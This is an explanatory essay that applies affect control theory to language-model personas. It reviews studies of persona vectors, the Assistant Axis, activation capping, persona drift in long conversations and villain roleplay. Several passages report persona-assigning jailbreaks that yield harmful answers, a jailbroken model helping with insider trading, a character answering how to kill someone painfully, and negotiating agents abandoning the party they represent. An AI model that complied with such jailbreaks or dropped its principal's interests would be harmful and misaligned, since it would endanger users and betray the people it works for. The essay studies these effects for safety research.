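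Suppose the Latin tutor normally marks with a strictness of 7 out of 10, and flattery lowers this to 4 for one reply. The student then submits an ordinary translation without flattery. The invented scores below show what each explanation predicts.

| What keeps the tutor strict | Reply to the flattery | Reply to the next translation |
|---|---|---|
| A set point | 4 | 9 |
| A habit | 4 | 7 |
| Continuation of the recent text | 4 | 5 |

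### Finding a persona inside a network

At each word, a model's internal activity is a list of several thousand numbers. To find the part that belongs to a persona, researchers ask the model the same questions in character and out of character. They average the activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, largely cancels out. The remainder is a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers can measure how far the model's activity lies along it during any later reply. They can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activity as it writes, and see whether its behaviour changes.

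*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen et al., 2025) used this method on single traits. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen's group prompted two small open models to show a trait and then to suppress it. The differences gave directions for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and a few milder traits such as humour. These directions predicted how narrow training would change a model's personality, and steering along them changed its behaviour.

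Researchers can use persona vectors to measure how far a model has departed from its persona, but the network itself might never compare its current state with a reference point or act to reduce the difference.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* extends the method from traits to whole characters. The researchers used the open models Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Each model played 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. Another model discarded answers that did not play the part. The researchers then averaged the activity in the middle of the network to get one point for each role, or two if the model sometimes played it only partly.

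Only 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these points. The main component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, but it was somewhere in the middle on the other main components.

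The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activity minus the average for all fully played roles. Steering models along this axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose.

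Steering along the axis also affected base models, which have had no post-training. Steering them towards the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants, and less likely to mention a religious purpose. These results fit the persona selection model.

However, the components account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity during ordinary chat replies. The models are also much less capable than current ones, and none had reasoning switched on.

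### What moves a model along the axis

The researchers had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists, explanations or edits kept a model in its usual persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

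The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. This fits a system that does not correct itself. If the models were correcting their own departures, a reply should also depend on how far the previous one had strayed.

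The analysis doesn't rule out a correction, though. Users' messages depend on what the model has just told them, so each message reflects some of the conversation's history. A clearer test would be to send the same message to a model that had strayed from its persona and one that had not, and compare the replies.

Jailbreaks that assign a persona move models much further. The researchers tried 1,100 combinations of such a prompt and a harmful question, and between 65% and 89% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced the rate considerably, usually by making the model give a harmless answer rather than refuse. But angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demons gave more harmful answers, so distance alone doesn't determine how harmful a persona is.

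Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a possible mechanism for the drift in emotional conversations. They studied a small Gemma 3 model using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that are easier to interpret. Two features were associated with what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character from the inside. One was active in 4.3% of the default Assistant's replies, but in 23% when the user expressed stress and 16% when the user expressed anger. The Assistant might then start using stage directions. Gemma switched into this mode at once, whereas a Llama model drifted into it over several turns.

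### Whether the persona comes back by itself

*The Assistant Axis* includes one conversation in which the model returns to its Assistant persona. A jailbreak made Qwen act as an information broker who helped with insider trading, which moved its position on the axis far from the Assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away. Requests for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back into the Assistant's range. When the user then asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests.

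The researchers see this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", a state to which the model tends to return. But Qwen had help returning, because the user had begun to send the sort of message that produces Assistant-like replies in any conversation. The refusals are more interesting because they suggest that the intervening replies changed how Qwen treated a harmful request, which continuation would explain better than a habit tied only to the latest message.

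In transcripts, too, models depend on outside help to return to their persona. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), an agent resumed its persona after the user contradicted it, and in *ContextEcho* (2026), a single reminder largely restored the Assistant's manner.

Beckmann and Butlin propose that personas occupy "basins of attraction", regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving. They count the Assistant as the best-supported basin, partly because it takes conversational pressure to move a model out of it. This is weaker than actively correcting a displacement, because a model could resist leaving the Assistant persona but do nothing to return to it once moved.

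Their own small experiment suggests that a persona might persist because of the internal activity stored from the model's earlier replies. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as a conscious being. They then moved that stored activity about 15% along the Assistant Axis and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unedited model answered "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, while the edited model answered every time that it was a language model.

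Qwen therefore seems to have reconstructed its persona partly from traces of its earlier replies. Such a reference shifts with each departure from the original persona, so it cannot pull the model back. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and it comes from one conversation with one model.

The closest test of whether models push back concerns the topic of a reply, not a persona. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday matters while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining how to calculate a probability and began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, although the steering continued. Llama recovered like this in 3.8% of its responses, and four smaller models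 did so less than 1% of the time. No model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering.

The model's self-correction resembles a car holding its speed on a hill, and the model's tendency to continue on-topic text explains only part of it. The steered model's text scored 9 out of 100 for relevance without an on-topic passage to continue, 30 with one, and 55 after the model corrected itself.

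McKenzie and colleagues also found that the restart does not require a monitor of internal activity. An unsteered model that received the off-topic opening as its own text restarted more often than the steered one. This is not a serious objection to affect control theory, which also describes a comparison between events and a standard. A chat model's events are in the text, and here the standard was the user's question.

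A bigger problem is that nobody has shown a correction that grows with the distance a persona has moved. Recoveries became more common as the steering increased to a moderate strength, then rarer as the output broke down into repetition. The researchers counted how often the model recovered but did not measure how strongly it compensated.

### A corrector from outside

*The Assistant Axis* also describes a way to hold a model in place, called activation capping. While the model processes each word, the researchers measure how far its activity h extends along the axis v. If the value is below a chosen threshold τ, they add exactly what is missing:

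h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

They set τ at about the average position of an ordinary Assistant reply and applied the cap to several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama. This cut the rate of harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. When a simulated user was withdrawing from other people, the uncapped Qwen promised to be their companion for ever, while the capped version gently suggested contact with others.

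The cap is a complete control loop, with a set point (τ), a measure of departure from it, and a correction equal to the shortfall. But the researchers added it to the network from outside, so it is evidence that a persona can be controlled at that point, but not that the model controls its own persona. Unlike deflection control, the cap works in only one direction and does nothing when a reply is more Assistant-like than usual.

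A model that needs a cap may still have a corrector of its own, because the jailbreak may have replaced the set point. The model's position on the axis can't show whether it failed to maintain the Assistant persona or is now maintaining the broker persona instead.

### What changes inside a model that takes a role

If a role had its own set point, adopting it should change more than the tone of the replies. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined whether beliefs change too. They had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and false ones the person would have rejected. They then used a probe they had trained to tell true statements from false ones.

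With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time, yet the probe still classified the character's false beliefs as false. To test how deeply a model could adopt a role, Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models in three ways. The first used examples of the character's answers. The second, open character training, was a longer process that used a written account of the character's voice and worldview, along with the model's descriptions of itself in the role. The third produced emergent misalignment, a broad malice like that of the model trained on insecure code.

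The table gives the results for Llama. In the first column, 0 means no change and 1 means a shift from the average false statement to the average true one. The other columns show how often the model stood by a false claim when told that many experts disagreed, and how often it relied on the claim in later reasoning.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
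| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable to the others because its falsehoods are different, and its 0.28 is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds as well as to whether the model treats it as true. Still, the gap between the first two rows is large, and the models in both were given the same characters to play.

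The challenge in this test puts only slight pressure on the persona. A model trained on examples to play Darwin usually gave up its belief in the ether, but often kept speaking as Darwin. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues similarly found that a model can fully adopt a persona's voice while its answers to questions of value change little. So in a lightly trained role, the manner of speaking seems to survive better than the views. One explanation is that the Assistant's standards still apply, so retracting a falsehood breaks the role but restores the Assistant's accuracy.

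Other beliefs change more easily. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma 3 27B. A probe for factual truth still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, so it now labeled answers true that it had previously labeled false. A script written by a different model had a similar effect, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker one.

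The two studies are compatible, because Lampinen and colleagues used conversations that cast the model itself in a role, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested beliefs about the world. But the Lampinen result is hard to reconcile with a set point. If a model's representation of what it is serves as a reference, it should be among the last things to change, yet a few turns of someone else's dialogue reversed it.

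Preferences also change with the role. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe on internal activity to predict how much a model favoured each one. In the default Gemma 3 27B, harmless tasks scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.2 points higher. A comparison probe that used another model's encoding of the same text did not show this reversal. Steering Gemma along the probe's direction could move its probability of choosing a task from about 1% to 99%, and under the evil persona, steering made its open-ended answers more evil.

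The direction therefore seems to represent what is good by the current character's standards. Affect control theory predicts that villains defend their identities as nurses do, which would require something like this. The direction is the best candidate so far for part of the comparison the theory requires. However, Gilg and colleagues measured how models rated tasks they might do, and the theory also requires a reaction to what the actor has just done. It would be much stronger evidence if the probe's score fell after a strict tutor gave away a mark, and this made the next reply sterner.

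The result may not hold for larger models. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen 3.5 122B, and the probe did not transfer to a version of that model trained to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of preferences that stay the same under every persona. One might expect such preferences if a single hidden agent were playing all the parts.

Some of the Assistant's features remain when the model is assigned another role. Danilov and colleagues compared the default Assistant with a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five. Characters in stories that the model wrote largely lacked the Assistant's features. An assigned role therefore seems to add to the Assistant more than it replaces it. If the model has an internal reference point, it may well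 be the Assistant. This would fit the finding in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) that assigned personas fade towards the model's ordinary behaviour in long dialogues.

### Whether the axis is a position in EPA space

None of these directions was designed to measure evaluation, potency or activity, but there is evidence that networks contain something similar. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the earlier comparison with survey ratings, replacing the embedding tables with the middle layers, where the network has already combined words with their context. In two Llama models, the three main components together closely matched the three from the survey, but individually only evaluation matched well. The middle layers therefore seem to hold much of what the human ratings contain, but not with potency and activity as separate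 main components.

At first sight, the Assistant Axis could be part of the same space. When the researchers repeated their analysis with traits, calm and conscientious were at the Assistant's end of the main component, and mercurial and bitter were at the other. This looks like a contrast between good, quiet traits and bad, lively ones.

The roles don't fit well with reading the axis as an EPA position. People would surely rate an angel and a demon as opposites in evaluation, yet the two are about equally far from the Assistant. In Llama, the roles furthest from the Assistant on the main component include both the hermit and the leviathan, which must differ greatly in potency. All these roles are unlike a helpful professional, so the axis is closer to a rough measure of deflection for one identity, the Assistant, than to an EPA position. That measure would still be incomplete, because it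 leaves out the other person and the act.

Researchers could test the relation directly by finding directions for evaluation, potency and activity (EPA) in the same layer as the role points, then checking whether each role's position along them agrees with human ratings of the role's name. If it did, they could follow a persona's EPA profile from one reply to the next. No published study has done this.

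The Assistant Axis would be a poor substitute in the Latin tutor's case. "Tutor" is among the five roles nearest the Assistant's end of Llama's main component, so a strict tutor could become an obliging Assistant while barely moving along it.

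## How personas change over long conversations

A persona can change even when no one attacks it. In an ordinary lesson, the strict Latin tutor will sometimes be a little too kind or too harsh about a mistake. Affect control theory predicts that each small deflection leads to a small correction, so over a long conversation the tutor's behaviour should vary only slightly around the profile of a strict tutor.

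Even partial correction greatly limits drift over a long conversation. Suppose chance moves the tutor's strictness up or down by about one point in every reply. If half of each departure carried over to the next reply, the tutor would typically be about 1.2 points from its usual strictness after either 100 or 1,000 replies. If every departure carried over in full, the typical distance would be about 10 points after 100 replies and 32 after 1,000.

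### Three patterns behind one score

Researchers usually measure persona drift as distance from the persona the model started with. That distance can grow in at least three different ways. A model playing a tutor might drift at random, becoming chatty in one conversation and pompous in the next. It might instead return to the Assistant persona, becoming obliging and even-tempered every time, or converge on its conversation partner and begin to sound like a student. Researchers need further comparisons to tell these cases apart.

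| Pattern | Distance from the same model without a persona | Distance from the partner | Repeated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wandering | No consistent change | No consistent change | Spread apart |
| Return to the Assistant | Shrinks | No consistent change | End up alike |
| Convergence on the partner | No consistent change | Shrinks | Differ with the partner |

### Early experiments with pairs of agents

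*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models. For each model, two agents running on it discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, taken from a psychology study of how strangers become close. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the agents answered 14 questionnaires containing 40 scales in total, and the researchers counted a scale as stable if it showed no significant change. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family had 23 stable scales, the two larger ones had only 6 and 7, and GPT-4o had 5.

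These agents had no assigned persona. Choi and colleagues noticed that the larger models made up details about their own lives, which then became part of the context for their later replies. The small models often answered that they were an AI, so they were stable partly because they weren't really taking part. Adding a persona to the prompt helped only one of the two models that received one. With a persona, the largest Llama model stayed stable on 16 scales when playing outgoing, goal-oriented characters and on 10 when playing emotionally sensitive ones, while GPT-4o stayed stable on 2 and 6, respectively.

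This study's statistical tests detect shifts that many conversations share. Random drift would mostly cancel out across conversations, so it probably doesn't explain the changes. But the counts don't show what the agents were shifting towards. Convergence would also have been hard to see, since Choi and colleagues deliberately paired similar personas because earlier work had found agents adopting their partners' personas.

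*Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared how well agents kept their personas with different debate partners. Each agent was assigned a high or low level of five personality traits, and pairs debated 100 topics, such as whether nuclear energy is justified. A word-counting program estimated the traits from the transcripts. GPT-4o showed its assigned level of agreeableness in 68% and 65% of cases when it debated GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, respectively, but in only 52% when it debated a DeepSeek model, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing.

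The partner evidently mattered, but Bhandari and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o moved towards DeepSeek's traits, so this isn't evidence of convergence. DeepSeek also often ignored the debate's rules, which could have disrupted any opponent. The researchers had other models guess the traits as well. Most of these judges recognised high agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness much better than low levels, and they seldom recognised high neuroticism. A pleasant, diligent and calm Assistant showing through every character could explain this pattern, but so could a bias towards flattering labels among the judges. The scores covered whole debates, so they can't show whether a trait faded during one.

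### Fading into the Assistant

The best evidence that personas return to the Assistant comes from *Persistent Personas?*. The experimenters had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were everyday requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. They asked the same test questions starting from ten different points in each conversation. They did the same with the models without any persona, to see whether the characters were becoming more like them.

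The portrayals became less faithful as the conversations went on, especially when the user made everyday requests. The characters' scores on a personality test moved away from the right values for each character and towards the plain model's scores. The characters used their favourite phrases less and phrases typical of the plain model more. By the end, a program that looks for distinctive wording found 41% fewer differences between the characters and the plain model. Random changes would not have made the characters more like the plain model.

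The change also affected safety. At the start, Google's Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused.

Larger models faded less in this study, whereas Choi and colleagues found that larger models drifted more. The two results can both be right, because most of Choi's agents had no persona to keep and the larger ones invented one as they went along. The ability to invent a character might well help a model keep an assigned one.

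*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* describes a much more sudden return. An agent called Paul, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received scheduled automatic messages ("heartbeats") that prompted it to check for tasks. After several heartbeats, it began to refer to Paul as someone else. This happened because the surrounding software supplied the persona prompt at the start of a session but left it out when the session resumed, while the conversation history stayed in place.

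When the experimenters kept the prompt on every turn, Paul failed in none of 20 sessions. Without it, Paul failed in 37 of 40 sessions, in which the model either treated Paul as someone else or did not recognise that a person was writing to it. One heartbeat was enough to cause a failure in all ten sessions that had only one, and 15 did no more damage. The model therefore returned to its default identity abruptly rather than gradually.

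The user's contradiction had seemed to bring Paul back in the original incident, but when the experimenters repeated it, it restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. When they asked 18 recovered agents whom the user was talking to, only one answered as Paul and the rest answered as Claude, a change that a researcher scoring only the conversation's tone would have missed. All 17 agents that had kept the prompt answered as Paul.

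The underlying model may be easy to recognise even while a persona holds. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran a simulated social network in which five models took turns playing the same 43 personas. A simple classifier that used the wording of a single post or comment identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would identify the model 20% of the time and the persona only 2%. When the classifier had all of an agent's posts, it identified the model 80% of the time and the persona 73% of the time.

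A classifier that used only stylistic features still identified the model 76% of the time, but the persona only 22% of the time. The persona therefore seems to have mostly affected what the agents wrote about, while the model mostly affected their style. The simulation repeated the persona on every turn, so this was not a test of drift. But it suggests that a drift score based on style could detect strong traces of the underlying model even when the persona had not changed.

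### Away from the Assistant in coding sessions

The Assistant persona can drift too. *ContextEcho* draws on 57 real sessions between people and a coding agent, some with more than 1,000 user messages. The researchers copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded the copy afterwards, so the questions never affected the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

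A model might reply that it had no preferences after the filler, but choose Python and explain why after real coding work. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the Assistant's manner. In the session the researchers used to compare 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler.

When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Replacing a long history with a summary, as coding agents sometimes do, made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 replacements. Later tests in September 2026 found a large gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

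The size of the effect is uncertain. Sonnet 5's average gap was only 0.165 according to the main judge, and the average gaps from five judges differed even in direction, although the judges largely agreed on which models drifted more. Counts of hedging and expressive phrases in the main session give some independent support, since they showed the same shift without any judge.

Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had much the same effect as the real one, so the models were probably responding to the kind of text in their context and not to a particular history. The shift had a common direction, away from the Assistant, which rules out random drift. The models might have been becoming more like the developers, but the researchers did not compare the models' answers with the developers' messages. The models still gave Assistant-like answers to direct questions about what they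 were. This may be why *The Assistant Axis*, which measured internal activity in much shorter coding conversations, found them close to the Assistant.

### Sounding like the other party

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) looked directly for convergence in more than 2,500 conversations. In most of them, a customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. They counted an agent as echoing if it dropped its role and began to speak or decide as the other party would. In one conversation, the customer agent proposed a package as a hotel would, and the hotel agent accepted it.

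Agents echoed in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting, and typically did so after seven or more turns. Extra reasoning hardly changed the rate, which was 32.7% at low effort and 32.9% at high effort. Telling the customer agent to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. The agents completed 93% of transactions, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those, so a developer who checked only whether a sale went through would have missed it.

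Customers echoed sellers more often than sellers echoed customers, which simple convergence doesn't predict. A hotel agent answers questions, suggests options and completes the booking, which is close to what the Assistant does. A customer agent that slips into that role may therefore be returning to the Assistant. A seller agent that did the same would hardly seem to have left its role. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly suggest that training data may emphasise business roles. A fairer test of convergence would pair the customer agent with someone quite unlike the Assistant, such as a rude ticket tout, and check whether the customer became rude too.

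### Whether drift levels off

Affect control theory requires drift to stay within bounds. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift No More?* that it does. They compared a model's predicted next words with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the reference for staying on the original goal. In one test, three models played customers of a shop or an airline. Each model's difference from GPT-4.1 fluctuated within a fairly narrow band instead of growing.

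To look for a restoring force, they fitted a line to the change in drift from one turn to the next:

ΔD = a + bD

Here D is the drift at the current turn, not deflection. If b is negative, large drift tends to shrink, and drift settles at −a/b on average. For the smallest Llama model, that level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal twice.

A negative slope b is weaker evidence of a restoring force than it appears. Even if every departure were pure chance, an unusually large one would usually be followed by a smaller one, and b would be −1. Only a slope more negative than −1 would point to deflection control. For example, after flattery lowered the Latin tutor's strictness from 7 to 4, it would move to 5 under continuation (a slope of −0.33), return to 7 under a fixed habit (−1), and overshoot to 9 under a set point (−1.67).

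Dongre and colleagues could not have detected an overshoot because they measured distance but not direction. Strictness scores of 5 and 9 are both two points from 7, so their measure would not distinguish the tutor with a set point from the one that merely continues. Their equilibrium also includes any constant difference in wording between a Llama model and GPT-4.1, which would remain even if the Llama model kept perfectly to its goal.

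To support the theory, drift must also level off at the identity the theory predicts a persona will maintain. The coding agents settled quickly, but at some distance from the Assistant's usual manner. The fictional characters kept moving towards the plain model, which is a kind of limit, but not towards their own identities.

### Two plain explanations

The persona prompt may lose influence. It is usually a few lines long, and every exchange adds text that competes with it. *Persistent Personas?* suggests this dilution as a cause, and it would explain why reminders help. The prompt still fit within the models' limits. The longest conversation was about 110,000 tokens (words or parts of words), in a model that can take in 262,000.

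Dilution should depend mainly on the length of the conversation, but the characters faded faster under everyday requests even after the experimenters accounted for length. In *ContextEcho*, filler text as long as the coding session did not have the same effect. The content of a conversation must therefore matter too.

A model may also imitate its own earlier turns. In further tests with Paul, the experimenters replaced the heartbeats with a conversation with a person, full of details about the persona, and then removed the prompt. The agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions, so the conversation seems to have maintained the persona for a while. Imitation would also explain why interviews preserve a character better than requests for recipes do, since interviews keep producing replies in character. In *ContextEcho*, most of the models were continuing a transcript that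 a different model had written, and many of them drifted anyway, so they may imitate whatever replies the transcript presents as theirs.

Imitation can't start a fade, though, because the first replies are in character. Something else, such as a routine task or the prompt's weakening influence, has to produce the first plain replies, and imitation then makes the fade harder to reverse. The two explanations account for most of this evidence without assuming that the model compares its persona with a standard. Researchers could tell them apart by keeping the length of a conversation fixed and rewriting the model's past replies in or out of character, which should affect later replies only if the model imitates its past ones.

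### A comparison with identity inertia

None of these experiments estimated β, the BayesACT setting for how easily an identity moves, so any comparison with it is an interpretation. If every exchange made a character seem like the Assistant, and the strength of affect control, α, had its default value, then with the default β of 0.01 the character's identity would move about 1% of the way to the Assistant's in 100 exchanges. With a β of 0.1, it would move 63% of the way in 100 exchanges, and with a β of 1, it would move halfway in one exchange.

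The slow fade of the fictional characters therefore looks like a β of roughly 0.1, and the early shift in the coding sessions like a β of 1 or more. A persona that only fluctuated, as the original theory predicts, would have a β near the default.

However, β governs only how quickly an identity changes, and these experiments also show the direction of the change. BayesACT measures each change from the current estimate, so a model with a high β would move toward whatever identity events implied. Interviews mostly confirm a character, but the characters faded in interviews too. That is easier to explain if the Assistant remains present as a second identity, as the executive Sara Sim keeps her home identity while she is at work.

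Echoing fits even less well. When a BayesACT agent is uncertain about its identity, it infers it partly from how others treat it. A hotel agent treats a customer as a customer, so a high β should mostly strengthen the customer agent's identity as a customer, but the agents that echoed moved in the opposite direction.

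## Villain roles and jailbreak framing: when a prompt assigns a different identity

The customer agents that began to speak like sellers lost their identity without being told to. A prompt can also assign a new identity outright, as when a user tells the strict Latin tutor that it is now a bully who enjoys humiliating students. Affect control theory predicts quite precisely how a bully should behave, but the prediction applies only if the model takes the new identity as its own.

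### How a bad identity reverses the predictions

Bergstrand and Jasper (2018), in *Villains, Victims, and Heroes in Character Theory and Affect Control Theory*, report that the average hero is seen as very good (2.61), very strong (2.69) and fairly lively (1.39). They describe villains as malevolent but also strong, since a weak villain would not be a threat. Heroes and villains therefore differ mainly in evaluation, and that difference is enough to reverse which acts cause deflection.

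A comparison of a tutor and a bully shows this. The tutor's and student's profiles come from *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Dialogues using Affect Control Theory*. The bully's comes from an example in the *inteRact* documentation, in which a chaplain chastises a scoundrel and the program relabels the chaplain with a profile of −2.84, 0.90 and 1.89, closest to "bully". The ratings for helping are the American ones used earlier (an evaluation of 3.43), and those for shouting are the ones Mostafavi and Porter used for the nurse (an evaluation of −1.08). The table applies Heise's simplified equation and counts only how good the actor seems.

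| Actor | Act towards a student | How good the actor then seems | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor (normally 1.50) | Helps | 2.32 | 0.68 |
| Tutor | Shouts | −0.43 | 3.73 |
| Bully (normally −2.84) | Helps | 0.41 | 10.59 |
| Bully | Shouts | −2.34 | 0.25 |

Shouting is out of character for the tutor, but it suits the bully better than helping suits the tutor. At BayesACT's default setting, these differences in fit make the tutor about 21 times as likely to help as to shout, and the bully about 31,000 times as likely to shout as to help. The bully's ratio is so large partly because helping is a very good act, while shouting is only moderately bad. The ratios are only illustrative because the full formula also counts changes in the student and in the act.

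A bully who is talked into a kind act should also correct for it, by being crueller than usual afterwards. On the same assumptions as for the nurse, a bully normally needs an act with an evaluation of about −2.2 to keep seeming like a bully. After helping a student, the bully would need one of about −4.6, which is below the bottom of the scale.

### Accepted, surface and rejected identities

If a model accepts the bully's identity, the last two rows of the table apply to it. Harmful acts confirm that identity, and refusing to do harm would be out of character.

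The model could also write the bully's lines while keeping its own identity as the tutor or the Assistant. BayesACT allows this kind of surface role if satisfying the user is worth the deflection. Each shout would still leave a gap of 3.73 to repair, so the bully should keep getting less cruel, and the model should take any opportunity to be kind.

However, a surface role need not cause deflection. When an actor plays Iago, the audience sees both a villain deceiving Othello and an actor entertaining them, and entertaining people is a good thing for an actor to do. Similarly, a researcher could code a bully's insult as "bully insults student" or as "assistant entertains user". The two codings would give very different deflections for the same text.

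Finally, the model could reject the identity, either by refusing to play the bully or by stepping out of the role. Rejection is the easiest of the three to recognise, because acceptance and a surface role can both produce a convincing bully.

Some studies of models' internal activity suggest that models can accept an assigned identity, at least partly, or play it only as a surface role. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the model's internal preferences reversed to favour harmful tasks, which looks like at least partial acceptance. Llama played historical figures from a prompt alone, but a probe still classified the figures' false beliefs as false, which looks more like a surface role.

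### How well models play villains

A model that accepted every identity equally easily should play villains about as well as heroes. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave models each character's profile and a scene to continue. Another model then listed every inconsistency with the character and rated how serious it was. Higher scores mean a more faithful portrayal. The last column gives each level's share of the larger collection they drew the test from.

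| Moral level | Example or description | Average score | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragons | Jean Valjean | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with questionable methods | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | Self-serving but not necessarily malevolent | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 | 2.6% |

The models played egoists much less faithfully than paragons, even though egoists are more common in fiction if this collection is typical. Models might play villains badly because fiction contains few of them, but scarcity would not explain the difference between egoists and paragons.

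The models also tended to make scheming characters openly aggressive. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, kept it a battle of wits. Bergstrand and Jasper cite an older account in which villains use sneakiness and innuendo as well as bullying, and heroes fight more openly. By that account, the shouting queen is still hostile but has lost part of what makes her a villain. In EPA terms, her evaluation is probably about as low as before, but her activity is much too high.

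Models have trouble sustaining anger even in characters who are not villains. *LLMs Can Talk, but Can They Behave?* (Benton, Campbell and Riley, 2026) describes virtual characters that military staff used to practise difficult conversations about workplace violations. The characters could be briefly nervous or uncertain, but they struggled to stay angry, defensive or domineering, and often accepted apologies unrealistically quickly. The conference abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this was.

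In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) told 12 small and medium-sized open models to write as people in particular moods. The text was generally more pleasant and less excited than requested. They then had the four best models hold conversations between two agents. When one agent started very happy and the other very unhappy, the difference in pleasantness in three of the models shrank from about 2 points to 0.4 or less over 20 rounds. In the fourth, Mistral, it fell only from 1.9 to 1.4. In one conversation, an agent named Alex begins by predicting another disaster, and two replies later is delighted at the thought of getting into trouble with Marie.

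This result is weaker evidence against affect control theory than it seems. Alex was in a bad mood but had an ordinary identity, and the theory predicts that an ordinary person will recover from a bad mood in pleasant company. Only a character with a hostile identity should stay hostile. Some of the flattening may also come from the measurement, because the moods were estimated by an automatic classifier, and imperfect classifiers tend to rate extreme cases as closer to the middle.

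### Defending the Assistant or avoiding certain content

A model that plays villains badly might be defending its Assistant persona, as a nurse would resist being made to seem cruel. Alternatively, safety training may have made certain content, such as lies and threats, harder for the model to write no matter which character is speaking. The second explanation doesn't require the model to compare the role with the Assistant.

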